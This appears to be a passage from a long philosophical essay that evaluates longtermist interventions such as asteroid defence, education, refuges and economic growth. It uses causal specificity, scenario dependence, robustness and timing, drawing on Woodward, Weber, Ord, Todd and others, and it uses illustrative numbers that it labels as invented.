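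Gebharter and Eronen measure proportionality by dividing the mutual information by the joint entropy. The result is always 1 minus the figure in the last column, so the dial and the reliable switch score 1 and the half-time faulty switch scores 0.27. By this measure, proportionality is the same as one-to-one specificity between values. It still differs from one-to-one specificity between variables and from fine-grained influence.

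All these figures depend on how finely one divides up the settings. If a biologist treats the two resistant variants as one, and does the same for the other two, the relation in the four-variant strain becomes one-to-one. Bourrat objects that anyone comparing many strains should describe the same physical change in the same way throughout, and that in most strains two variants would not be interchangeable. But he admits that there is no general rule for deciding which cases belong in the comparison, which is much the same problem as deciding what counts as one causal step.

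### Which settings should count

Weber (2016), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, welcomed the measure of mutual information but objected to some of the ways Griffiths and colleagues had applied it. One of their examples was the fruit-fly gene DSCAM. Before a cell makes a protein from this gene, it splices (cuts and rejoins) an RNA copy of the gene, which it can do in 38,016 ways. They put the specificity of splicing at 15.2 bits. They put the specificity of the DNA at zero, because the fly-brain neurons they were comparing all have the same DNA sequence.

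Weber proposed counting the changes that natural processes could produce with a reasonable probability and that would leave the rest of the organism working normally, such as two ordinary mutations. He thought that counting only the variation found in an actual population made the answer depend too heavily on which population one picks, and that counting every physical possibility would include "mad" scenarios such as splicing machinery that changes its rules after every cut. He calculated that two substitutions in a protein of 333 amino acids give the DNA a specificity of about 24.4 bits, well above the figure for splicing.

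So DNA can score zero or well above splicing, depending on which variation one counts. Weber's criterion seems reasonable for a biologist who wants to know what a gene could do. But someone who wants to explain why one neuron in a particular brain differs from its neighbour still has good reason to look at splicing, and the formula can't determine which question is better.

### Permissive and instructive causes

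In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a developing salamander, which then grew two heads. Biologists at first thought that the transplanted cells had supplied the instructions for building a head. Later experiments showed that the neighbouring cells already had this capacity and the transplant had only triggered it. Biologists call such a trigger a permissive cause, as opposed to an instructive cause, which supplies the detail of what happens.

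Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. To test this, Calcott modelled a board with two slots at the top, four buckets at the bottom and a pattern of pins in between. A ball goes into a slot, bounces off the pins and lands in a bucket. The slots represent the trigger, and the pins represent the developmental machinery. He simulated about 3.3 million arrangements of pins and discussed four of them in detail.

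The choice of slot carries only 0.184 bits about the bucket when the pins are evenly spaced, and none when they funnel every ball into one bucket. Neither arrangement gives the slots the reliable effect that a trigger needs, so low specificity alone does not make a cause permissive. In the other two arrangements, the choice of slot carries exactly 1 bit. One sends each slot's balls to either of two buckets at random, and the other sends each slot's balls to a single bucket. Only the second makes the slots a reliable trigger, but the mutual information is the same in both.

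Calcott therefore required that a cause also be precise, meaning that knowing its state leaves no uncertainty about the effect. He also stopped simply comparing the scores of two causes. The slots are a precise trigger only because of where the pins are, so he asked how moving the pins changes what the slots do. On his analysis, the pins are instructive because they control how another cause works.

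Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, replied that precision partly duplicates Woodward's earlier notion of one-to-one specificity, and that a direct comparison works if one uses both measures. His measure, variation of information, separates the two arrangements that tie at 1 bit, since it is 1 bit when each slot leads to two buckets and zero when each leads to one. Calcott's approach still has an advantage when one cause matters only because of the state of another, which is common in longtermist projects.

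### Asteroid defence and education

Bourrat lists genetics, drug design, microbiome research and epidemiology among the fields where people have used Woodward's framework. Nobody seems to have used these measures to compare longtermist options before. The numbers in the application that follows are invented for illustration.

Suppose a large asteroid is heading for the Earth and the effect of interest is whether it hits. If a deflection system always works, the asteroid misses when the system is in place and hits when it isn't, so the variation of information is zero. The system also has few other effects, apart from employing some engineers and perhaps improving some rockets. Asteroid defence is therefore about as specific as any large project could be, in both versions of the one-to-one sense.

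An asteroid deflection system has little fine-grained influence. A cause with two settings can carry at most 1 bit of information about its effect. Engineers could design the system in dozens of ways, but the extra options add no information if they all make the asteroid miss. The people who run the system can use it to decide whether there will be later centuries, but not what happens in them.

Education has far more settings. A ministry can change many things, such as the subjects, the teaching methods and the length of schooling, and many of these choices lead to different results. If the effect of interest is what pupils know at sixteen, education has much more fine-grained influence than asteroid defence. But its causal relations are much less one-to-one between variables, because schooling also affects earnings, health, voting and friendships.

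If the effect is the state of the world in a thousand years, the number of settings may matter very little. Imagine four curricula and four possible futures, where each curriculum gives a different future a probability of 0.28 and the other three 0.24 each. If the curricula are equally likely, the ministry's choice carries only about 0.003 bits of information about which future occurs.

That calculation treats the probabilities as facts about the world. Curricula might instead determine the distant future quite strongly, but in ways that nobody can work out in advance. A planner could not use that influence without knowing which curriculum leads to which future. Beckstead's definition depends on what people can foresee, so an intervention can be broad in his sense whether its actual influence on the far future is strong or weak.

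Some targeted work gives fine control. People who draft a lasting constitution aim at a fairly narrow class of effects, those on how one country governs itself, and they can choose among many clauses with different results. If the text binds later generations, their work is more one-to-one than general education and gives finer control than asteroid defence. So a person who praises a targeted project for being "specific" could mean that it has few side effects, that each choice reliably produces one result, or that there are many results to choose from, and asteroid defence is specific only in the first two senses.

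The verdict on asteroid defence also depends on which effect we choose. Suppose an asteroid is coming, and the four possible outcomes are human extinction and three kinds of surviving civilisation. Without a deflection system, humanity dies out. With one, any of the four outcomes may follow, because something else might still destroy humanity. If those four outcomes are then equally likely, the deflection system is like the faulty switch, and it carries 0.55 bits if it is in place half the time.

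In biological terms, asteroid defence looks like a permissive cause of a good future. It allows history to continue, but what follows depends on institutions, values and many other things. The analogy is loose, since Calcott's permissive causes are precise, unlike asteroid defence. Still, it fits MacAskill's distinction between avoiding catastrophe and improving the futures in which humanity survives. Education might be an instructive cause, but only if different kinds of schooling reliably lead to different futures, which nobody has shown.

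An intervention can have many effects without being haphazard. In *Coherent Causal Control*, Weber describes how insulin makes organs take up glucose, makes the liver store it, promotes the production of fat and slows its breakdown. These effects all help the body store energy after a meal. The effects of a broad social reform might likewise support one another, or they might work against each other, like the harmful paths that worried Wiblin. A funder can't tell which to expect just from knowing that the reform has many effects.

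A dangerous asteroid may also never come. Suppose the chance of one in the relevant period is 1 in 100 and the deflection system is equally likely to be present or absent. Averaged over all cases, the system's presence or absence carries only about 0.005 bits of information about whether an asteroid hits. This figure combines how well the system works with how likely it is to be needed. Following Calcott, one can separate the two by holding fixed whether an asteroid is coming. The system then carries 1 bit if one is coming and none otherwise. The 1 bit describes pathway specificity, and a profile should record the 1-in-100 chance under scenario dependence.

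### What nobody can measure

Calculating either measure for the far future requires the probability of every relevant outcome under every setting of the cause. No trial can supply these probabilities. Nobody can even list the outcomes, and a longer or shorter list would change the entropies.

Choosing which settings to count is just as difficult. Hardly any government has ever had a system for deflecting asteroids, so if we counted only actual variation, asteroid defence would carry almost no information however well it worked. If we counted every conceivable curriculum, education could get a very high score from options that no ministry would ever adopt. Weber's approach suggests counting the options that somebody could realistically carry out. People will disagree about what is realistic, and a wealthy foundation may have more options than a single donor.

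Another difficulty is that both measures treat outcomes as mere labels. Bourrat says that information theory is not well suited to variables whose values have an order or a size, but longtermists care about outcomes that differ vastly in value. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of human extinction from 20 to 19 per cent. If the programme is equally likely to go ahead or not, whether it does carries about 0.0001 bits of information about whether humanity survives. Yet the cut in risk is worth a hundredth of the value of humanity's survival. A funder who ranked projects by bits would put this programme below a light switch and almost anything else that reliably affects its target.

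Someone who fixes the effect and the realistic options beforehand can still make rough comparisons. The funder choosing between disaster shelters and a school for gifted children could ask how many distinct results she could bring about by spending the money differently, and how much each project would change besides its intended effect. For the shelters, where the intended effect is that enough people survive a catastrophe, the answers are probably "two or three" and "not much". For the school, both answers are "a lot" if she is thinking about the pupils' own lives. If she is thinking about the year 3000, she can't usefully answer the first question and should leave that part of the profile blank.

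## Dependence on a particular scenario

Scenario dependence is how much of an intervention's expected value comes from a few scenarios. A perfect system for deflecting asteroids is worth almost nothing in a century without dangerous asteroids, while competent public administration is useful in nearly any century. Beckstead's 2017 restatement made scenario dependence the main difference between targeted and general changes.

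### Stable and sensitive causes

Scenario dependence is closely related to stability, one of Woodward's three properties of causal relationships. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim sensitive, or unstable, if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail if they were somewhat different. A rock that hits a bottle will break it at many temperatures, in many places and in most weather. But if Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if Suzy scratches her nose, her scratch causes the bottle to break only because of his promise. People can rely on a stable relationship in new situations, as the blog post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* points out.

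Judging how stable a relationship is overall requires a set of background conditions and a way to weight them. Woodward imagines a gene that produces a certain trait only if the embryo spends its first week at between 15 and 18°C. The link between gene and trait is sensitive if other temperatures are common where the organism lives. Which conditions matter also depends on the discipline. Economists worry if a generalisation fails when relative costs change, but not if it would fail after surgery on everybody's brain.

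Woodward adds that sensitivity does not depend on how many steps a causal chain has, since that number changes with the level of detail in which the chain is described.

A scenario is in effect a large set of background conditions, so the link between a project and its benefits is unstable if the project works in only one scenario. But scenario dependence also reflects how likely each scenario is and how much the project is worth in it.

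Careful wording can make a claim more stable without making a project more widely useful. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) compares the claim that high cholesterol causes heart disease with the claim that high low-density cholesterol does. The second claim is more stable because it includes a condition that the first leaves out, but it doesn't apply to more cases. The paper therefore distinguishes "guidance", which comes from naming such conditions, from "breadth", which comes from holding in more circumstances. Similarly, "this deflection system will save us if an asteroid is coming" is true in far more futures than "this deflection system will save us", but the system is no more likely to be needed.

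### Three projects with the same expected value

Suppose the coming century will turn out in exactly one of four ways, with the probabilities shown in the table. Project A stockpiles protective equipment that is useful only in an engineered pandemic. Project B trains civil servants and does a little good whatever happens. Project C makes biological research cheaper, which speeds up medicine in most futures but makes an engineered pandemic much worse. All the numbers are invented.

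| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in steady growth (probability 0.4) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Value in stagnation (0.3) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Value in a great-power war (0.2) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Value in an engineered pandemic (0.1) | 40 | 4 | −32 |
| Expected value | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected value if the pandemic's probability is 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

One way to measure how widely a project's value is spread is the effective number of scenarios. Ecologists and political scientists use the same formula to count species or parties of unequal size. Each scenario contributes its probability multiplied by the project's value in it, and dividing this by the total expected value gives the scenario's share, s. The effective number is then

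N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

All of A's expected value comes from the pandemic, so the pandemic's share is 1 and N is 1. B's shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.30, so N is about 3.3.

The difference matters if the funder has misjudged the probabilities. Suppose the pandemic's true probability is 0.05, and the other three probabilities rise in proportion so that the total is still 1. A's expected value falls from 4 to 2, while B's stays at 4.

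If the funder knew the probabilities exactly and cared only about expected value, she would have no reason to prefer B to A, though she might still feel drawn to B. Blanchard and colleagues note that two causal relationships can be equally strong on average even if one holds throughout a population and the other holds strongly in some parts and not at all in others. They cite evidence that people prefer explanations based on the more stable relationship. If people judge projects in the same way, some of the appeal of broad work may be unrelated to its expected value.

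### Three meanings of "robust"

People often call projects like B robust, but the word has at least three meanings here, and the three projects show how they differ.

A project may be robust because it works in many scenarios. B helps in all four, C in three and A in one.

An intervention may also be robust because it does harm in few scenarios or none. A passes this test as well as B does, since a useless stockpile is only a waste, but C fails. In his interview with Beckstead, Wiblin described moral improvement as "either neutral or good", and Beckstead agreed. That claim is about the sign of the effect, and would be true even if moral improvement turned out to be useless in most futures.

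Economic growth is a harder case. Wiblin objected that tools for general productivity also help people who do harm, deliberately or not. Beckstead replied that faster growth reduces some risks and increases others. Some risks build up for as long as a society stays at a certain stage, such as having nuclear weapons but no lasting way to prevent their use, and faster growth shortens that stage. Other risks arise when a society reaches a new stage, and faster growth leaves less time to prepare for them. He guessed that growth was good on balance. If so, it could still be harmful in scenarios where the risks of arriving unprepared are larger.

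In the third sense, a project is robust if it keeps its rank among the alternatives when the probabilities change. Such questions arise in research on decision-making under deep uncertainty, where people may be able to list what could happen but not say how likely each possibility is. In the 2000s, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making, a method in which analysts use a computer model to test policies in many possible futures and look for a policy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of them (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022, *Tough enough?*).

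An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions representing the plausible futures. They also varied the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was better than taxes alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. Policymakers could therefore choose it without agreeing on the exact probabilities, as long as they agreed that neither was small.

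There is no such agreement about the three invented projects if the funder thinks the pandemic's probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2. At 0.05, C is best and A is worst. At 0.2, A is worth 8 and C is worth nothing, so the order is reversed. B is worth 4 throughout and comes second at every probability except 0.1, where all three tie. B's rank is therefore the most stable, but B is never the single best choice. The case for B is that its lowest expected value over this range is 4, compared with 2 for A and zero for C.

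Lempert and colleagues often measure performance by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available one in a given scenario. Suppose the funder is choosing only between A and B. B falls short by 36 units in a pandemic, and A falls short by 4 in each of the other three scenarios. If a regret of 4 counts as small, A is robust in all four scenarios and B in only three. But analysts also measure regret as a fraction of the best possible result. By that measure, A falls short by 100 per cent in three scenarios and B by 90 per cent in one, so B looks more robust. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the method's developers don't specify how much regret counts as small.

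They trace Lempert's idea back to a rule proposed by Martin Starr in the 1960s, which gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and picks the option that is best on the most assignments. Project A is best whenever the pandemic's probability is above 0.1, which is true of 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the assignments. C is best on the other 27 per cent and B on none. The rule therefore picks A, even though A works in only one scenario.

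If the funder instead counts the assignments on which a project is good enough, the result depends on the minimum expected value she requires. If the minimum is 2, B passes on every assignment, A on 86 per cent and C on 39 per cent. If it is 5, B never passes, and A passes most often, on 67 per cent.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise the more basic objection that counting scenarios or assignments equally seems to bring back the probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. A funder who ranks projects by the number of scenarios in which they are good enough gets the same ranking as someone who considers all the scenarios equally likely and cares only whether a project is good enough. In the example, she would be giving a pandemic a one-in-four chance when her best guess is one in ten. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may be answerable when people count probability assignments,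 because perhaps no assignment is uniquely correct. They find it harder to avoid when people count scenarios, since exactly one scenario will come true.

### Where the effective number fails

The effective number of scenarios has the same weakness, since it also depends on how many scenarios someone lists. Suppose the funder divides steady growth into two scenarios of probability 0.2 each, according to whether a coin lands heads or tails. The squares of B's shares now add up to 0.22 instead of 0.30, so its effective number rises from 3.3 to about 4.5, even though neither the project nor the world has changed. Under Starr's rule, the split also reduces the share of assignments on which A is best from 73 to 66 per cent.

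Negative values cause a worse problem. C's shares are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.8, which add up to 1, but their squares add up to 1.8. C therefore has an effective number of 0.56, and it makes no sense for a project to depend on about half a scenario. Ignoring the minus signs when calculating the shares gives about 3.8, which is higher than B's figure because it counts the harm C does in a pandemic as a source of value.

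A less obvious problem is that B doesn't get the highest possible score. A project worth 2.5 in steady growth, 3.3 in stagnation, 5 in a war and 10 in a pandemic would get one unit of expected value from each scenario, so its effective number would be 4, the maximum. Yet halving the pandemic's probability lowers this project's expected value to about 3.7, while B's doesn't change.

It may be better to ask directly what happens when a probability changes. If one scenario becomes less likely and the others rise in proportion, the project's expected value falls by

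(the drop in probability) × (its value in that scenario − its average value in the others)

If the pandemic's probability drops by 0.05, A loses 0.05 × (40 − 0) = 2 and B loses nothing. For C the result is 0.05 × (−32 − 8) = −2, so C gains 2. The test works with negative values, and splitting steady growth into two scenarios by a coin toss doesn't change the result. However, the funder must say which probability she doubts. A project worth 10 in steady growth and nothing elsewhere has the same expected value and effective number as A, but it becomes slightly more valuable if the pandemic is less likely.

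### How to divide the future

Even this test needs a list of scenarios. One reasonable requirement for a useful list is that each project has about the same value throughout any given scenario. If "great-power war" includes both a brief naval clash and a full nuclear exchange, a single value for a fallout shelter in that scenario means very little.

Robust Decision Making uses a similar principle. Its algorithms search the simulated futures for the factors that determine whether a policy meets its goals, and these factors define the scenarios. Analysts can also revise the set of futures as they go. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how analysts planning flood walls might do this to bring out the differences that matter for the decision.

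A set of scenarios that suits one project may not suit another. Dividing possible futures by whether an asteroid is coming may be enough to assess asteroid defence, but it is nearly useless for assessing a campaign against nuclear weapons. Comparing the two projects requires a single list of scenarios detailed enough for both, and that list may get longer with each project added.

Dividing the future into scenarios also requires a rule for when to stop. Scenario dependence matters mainly because the funder's probabilities may be wrong, so it seems sensible to separate two futures only if she could be wrong about one without being equally wrong about the other. An astronomical survey could show that an asteroid impact is less likely than she thought without changing what she knows about pandemics, so these belong in separate scenarios. Steady growth with a coin landing heads and steady growth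 with it landing tails belong in the same scenario, because nothing she could learn about the economy would make one more likely than the other. This rule requires judgement, but it at least excludes divisions whose only effect is to raise an intervention's score.

The choice of scenarios may also reflect what people hope for. Joshua Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, reports that people are more likely to think of a possibility if they consider it good, even after accounting for how probable they think it is. Woodward replied that values influence which changes people consider, but not whether a causal relationship would survive a given change. A planner who hopes humanity will settle other planets might list six versions of that future and group all other futures into a seventh scenario. Work on rockets would then seem useful in six of the seven scenarios.

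Some futures will be missing from every list. Beckstead suggested in the interview that broad interventions might be particularly good at dealing with such "unknown unknowns". Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure whether to accept a related argument, that a policy which does acceptably in all the scenarios people have thought of is more likely to avoid disaster in the ones they haven't. The argument is most plausible when the unforeseen futures resemble the listed ones in the ways that matter. For example, B's training would probably be useful in a fifth scenario if there were still civil servants in it.

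### Refuges and economic growth

An intervention can depend little on a particular scenario even if it works by only one causal path. Refuges, like the disaster shelters that Beckstead investigated, can be useful in several scenarios, though they work by essentially one path, in which people go in, survive, come out and start again.

Suppose that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and an asteroid impact each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that a refuge is worth 100 units in each case and nothing otherwise. The refuge has an expected value of 3 units, and its effective number of scenarios is 3. A deflection system that helped only against the asteroid would have an effective number of 1. If the funder has overestimated the chance of a pandemic by a factor of two, the refuge still has an expected value of about 2.5 units.

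The refuge has a 97 per cent chance of never being useful, which the effective number does not reflect. If the funder had treated "global catastrophe" as one scenario, the number would be 1 instead of 3. The rule about separate errors only partly supports keeping the three apart, because she might have overestimated all three for the same reason, such as underrating how well people outside would cope. The refuge's value would then fall by about half. Adding more paths, such as a second food supply or another way out, would make the refuge more reliable in a catastrophe but would not reduce its dependence on these scenarios.

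Economic growth is close to the opposite case, because it can improve the future in many ways. Richer countries can pay for more research, better health care and stronger institutions, and Beckstead thinks that faster-growing societies tend to be more peaceful and more open to social progress. But most of these benefits take time to build up. If a policy raises annual growth from 2 to 2.1 per cent, the economy will be about 1 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and about 10 per cent larger after a hundred.

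If a war, a new technology or some other upheaval is equally likely to end ordinary growth in ten years or in a hundred, and the policy's value is proportional to the extra wealth at that point, then the longer future accounts for ten-elevenths of the expected value. The effective number of scenarios is about 1.2 out of a possible 2. Finding more ways for wealth to improve the world would hardly change this number if they all needed the same decades of growth.

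## Timing and leverage

Faster economic growth takes decades to produce its benefits, whereas a refuge is useful from the day it opens. Which is the better use of money depends partly on when the danger comes and partly on how much good the next dollar would do in each. Timing and leverage are the last two entries in an intervention's profile, and people who argue about broad and targeted work often rely on one of them without saying so.

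### Three dates

Suppose a foundation pays in 2027 for a four-year course that trains doctors to handle new diseases, and a dangerous pandemic starts in 2040. The date of the work is 2027, and the date of the event is 2040. The lag, the time between an intervention and the effect that makes it valuable, is four years, so the doctors are ready in 2031, nine years before the pandemic. If the pandemic had started in 2029, the course would have come too late.

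People use "long-term" loosely, both for work that takes a long time and for work that concerns a distant event. For example, a campaign about an event a century away may succeed in a month, while a research programme may take fifteen years and concern an event expected in sixteen.

A funder rarely knows the date of the event, but she may have a rough idea of how likely it is each year. If that chance is constant and the median wait is m years, a project with a lag of L years is ready before the event with probability

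2^(−L/m)

because the chance that the event is still to come halves every m years.

| Lag | Median wait of 2 years | Median wait of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 20 years | 0.001 | 0.50 |

If the median wait for the pandemic is 2 years, the yearly chance of it starting is about 29 per cent, and the four-year course has a 0.25 probability of finishing first. If the median wait is 20 years, the yearly chance is about 3.4 per cent, and the probability that the course finishes first rises to 0.87.

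If the funder thinks these two waits are equally likely, the course has a 0.56 chance of being ready in time. If she first averaged the waits to 11 years and then used the formula, she would get 0.78, which is far too optimistic. For a project with a lag of 40 years, the same shortcut is too pessimistic. It gives 0.08 instead of about 0.13, because nearly all of the chance comes from the case where the event arrives slowly. Benjamin Todd, who was running 80,000 Hours in 2020, mentions a related result by the economist Martin Weitzman in the 80,000 Hours episode on varieties of longtermism. The result is that someone unsure what discount rate to use should give more and more weight to the lowest plausible rate as she looks further ahead.

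Effects can also wear off. Suppose the doctors retire or forget their training ten years after the course ends. The chance that the pandemic falls within those ten years is 0.24 if the median wait is 2 years and 0.25 if it is 20 years, so the two cases are now almost equally good. If the pandemic is probably near, the main danger is that the training comes too late, so a faster course would help most. If it is probably distant, the funder would do better to pay for refresher courses.

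### When each kind of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. He began with a reason for delay, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help.

Ord imagines a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. It may later become clear that AI was not the most serious danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could have avoided these mistakes by working later. Ord therefore thinks that, other things being equal, work against existential risk is worth more the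 later it is done.

Some kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting means checking whether a group is heading in the wrong direction and, if so, correcting its course. If effective altruists are training specialists on one risk when they need generalists, each year of delay adds more of the wrong specialists. Self-improvement means a lasting gain in someone's abilities that is easy to maintain, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Someone who earns a degree at twenty has more years to use it than someone who earns it at fifty.

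Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation doubles in two or three decades. Ord thinks building a movement could bring much higher returns for a while, and that an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. This growth levels off once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined. He also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

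Ord's remaining reason for starting early is serial depth. Some research needs many successive stages that extra staff cannot do in parallel, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure of this reason. The business examples he knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. If both figures are relative to later research, an hour spent on growth or direction could be worth a hundred times as much as an hour spent on specific research. The figures are guesses, and Ord offers no model for them. He also relied on surveys about when human-level AI would arrive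 that are now out of date, though his reasoning doesn't depend on those dates.

He concludes that early work should go mainly into setting direction, self-improvement, growth and general-purpose resources such as money, influence and supporters, because people working later can apply these to whatever the last steps turn out to be. He makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or that attracts academics and donors to the subject. A small study of one danger may therefore be worth doing early because it helps create a field, even if its findings are soon obsolete.

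After writing the essay, Ord added another reason for early work on specific risks, which he credits to Cotton-Barratt. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) gives the full argument. Its main claim is that, all else being equal, people should prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early. The argument assumes that nobody knows when the risk will come, that each extra unit of work reduces it by less than the last, and that the amount of work per year will grow. If the risk comes early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each of them will have made a larger difference.

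An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a danger is equally likely to come in 10 years or in 30. Researchers will have done 100 years of work on it by the earlier date and 1,000 by the later one, and the value of an extra year is 1 divided by that total. A year of work done now counts in both cases, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1/100 + 0.5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0055. A year of work done in fifteen years counts only if the danger comes late, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0005. The early work is worth eleven times as much, which is about enough to cancel a nearsightedness penalty of nine-tenths.

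### Patient and urgent longtermism

In the 80,000 Hours episode, Todd first classifies longtermists by when they expect the most important moments for making a lasting difference to the future. Patient longtermists expect these moments to come after the next few decades, or at least see nothing special about the present. Urgent longtermists expect some of them within the next few decades. Todd then divides the urgent group by whether people know what those moments are. He calls the view "targeted" if they do and "broad" if they don't.

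These are separate questions, so there are four combinations of answers. Todd names three, and the asteroid trust in the table is an invented example of the fourth.

| | People know which moments matter | People don't know which moments matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Within a few decades** | Targeted urgent: reduce a specific risk, such as engineered pandemics | Broad urgent: reduce the chance of a war between great powers, which would make many risks worse |
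| **Later** | No name: a trust that may spend its money only on deflecting asteroids, after astronomers find a dangerous one | Patient: build a movement, save money, and study which problems will matter |

Arden Koehler, interviewing Todd, asked whether patient longtermism could also be broad or narrow. Todd didn't find the narrow kind very plausible, but he agreed that patient longtermists might know more or less about the moments they were waiting for, and that this could affect how they prepared. He didn't want to call the patient view "broad", because in his experience people confuse broad with patient more than any other pair, though the two have quite different implications. A broad urgent longtermist wants to reduce risk immediately, so a fund that pays out in 2150 is of little use to her, whereas a patient longtermist wants such funds and people who will know how to spend them.

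Koehler also found broad urgent longtermism puzzling. MacAskill had proposed three conditions for an influential time: a lot could change, people are able to change it, and they know what to do. Koehler asked why people should regard the present as urgent if they don't know what to do. Todd replied that the other two conditions might be strong enough to outweigh ignorance. He accepted that ignorance is some reason for patience, and said that "all of these things are a spectrum".

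Rates of giving illustrate how gradual the spectrum is. Todd used a model by Phil Trammell, an Oxford researcher who argues for investing money now to spend on future opportunities. A philanthropist who believes the next hundred years are unusually influential would give away a couple of per cent of her funds each year, and a patient one perhaps a percentage point less. Someone who believes this of the next ten years would give about 10 per cent a year. In this model, spending depends much less on whether she is patient or urgent than on whether she thinks the key period is a century or a decade. Career choices also depend on the timescale. Todd sees no point in starting a PhD if the key moment is next year, but most longtermists would accept a few years of training for a moment a few decades away. In a separate post on patient longtermism, Todd adds that most people give some credence to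 both views, and that even those who take the patient view seriously would spend something on present dangers.

Todd uses "broad" to describe what people know about the future, and a project can be broad in this sense even if it has few causal paths. Suppose a diplomat tries to prevent a war between two great powers by securing a single agreement on a disputed border, and her plan depends on one vote in one parliament. This still counts as broad urgent work if she wants to prevent the war because a war would increase many different existential risks, some of them unknown.

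This may explain why people classify Ord differently. The EA Forum's *Urgent Longtermism* lists him as an advocate of the broad urgent position in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and Todd points out that unidentified risks rank second or third among the dangers in that book. But in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (2017), Ord says he thinks targeted interventions are better than broad ones, though he doesn't regard the case as settled. He adds that targeted work could aim at some other mechanism that helps humanity get through, rather than at the dangerous technology itself. Someone can consistently believe that unknown dangers are large and that precise projects are the best way to deal with them.

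### The arguments from 1500 and 1800

Several writers have defended broad work by imagining what an altruist of the past should have done. The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions quotes three versions of this argument.

Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel that describes a telephone and decides to help future people make the best use of rapid long-distance communication. This person knows almost nothing about how telephones might work, so drafting designs would be pointless. Beckstead thinks they should become a teacher, or fight political and religious threats to science.

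In the independent writer Gwern Branwen's 2014 version, an Englishman in 1500 worries that humanity might be destroyed and spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. Branwen considers this research worthless. By working, investing or making scientific discoveries, the man could have contributed to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

Brian Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2013, imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory, modern economics, computation or most of biology. If this person had tried to pick one concrete issue that would matter centuries later, he would almost certainly have picked the wrong one. Tomasik thinks he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and co-operative institutions would be important.

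The point predates effective altruism. In 1973, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb, according to an EA Forum note.

The three versions have roughly the same premises:

1. The problem that will matter most is a long way off.
2. People today can't identify it, or can't do useful specific work on it.
3. People closer to the time will be able to do both.
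4. Some work done today will make those later people more capable, whatever the problem turns out to be.
5. Our knowledge of the future is about as poor as that of people in 1500 or 1800.

Premises 1 to 4 say what the altruist of the past should have done, and premise 5 applies the lesson to the present.

The writers differ most over premise 2. Beckstead's reader has the right goal and lacks only the means. Branwen's Englishman has the wrong danger in mind, so even perfect execution would achieve nothing. Tomasik's altruist lacks the concepts he would need to choose a danger. Specific work could therefore become useful most easily in Beckstead's case, where it may need only one technical advance.

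Premise 4 is most doubtful in Branwen's version, because the growth that funded vaccines also funded nuclear weapons. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord gives a similar reason to doubt that simply improving science would help, since science leads to technology, which creates some of the risk. This objection applies less to Tomasik's list of peace and wisdom. All three writers also choose their broad projects with hindsight. A well-meaning person in 1500 might have thought that stamping out heresy was the best general way to help later generations, and would have been working against the science that Beckstead wants to protect.

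According to the EA Forum entry, Ord replies in *The Precipice* that premise 5 no longer holds, because most existential risk now comes from technologies that people have developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. People in 1500 had no such technologies to work on. Since people today can at least name the ones that worry them, targeted work should achieve much more than it could have then.

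He also questions whether premise 2 held in the past. In the 2017 interview he suggests that stockpiling food might have been one of the best things to do two or three hundred years ago. Nobody then knew that asteroids were a threat, but a person who feared the end of civilisation could reasonably have guessed that stored food would help, and it would have helped after an impact. Stored food works by one path, but it was a good bet even without knowing the danger because so many disasters interrupt food supplies.

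But Ord's reply covers only part of the future. He told Wiblin that most future threats are probably ones nobody has thought of yet. He expects these to matter less than their number suggests, because he hopes humanity will be much more careful by the time they arrive. Anyone who doesn't share this hope still has good reason to accept the argument about dangers that will appear in the twenty-second century. Tomasik doubts only that people can choose a concrete focus "more than a few decades out". He and Ord could agree about the next twenty years and disagree mainly about how much of the total danger comes after that.

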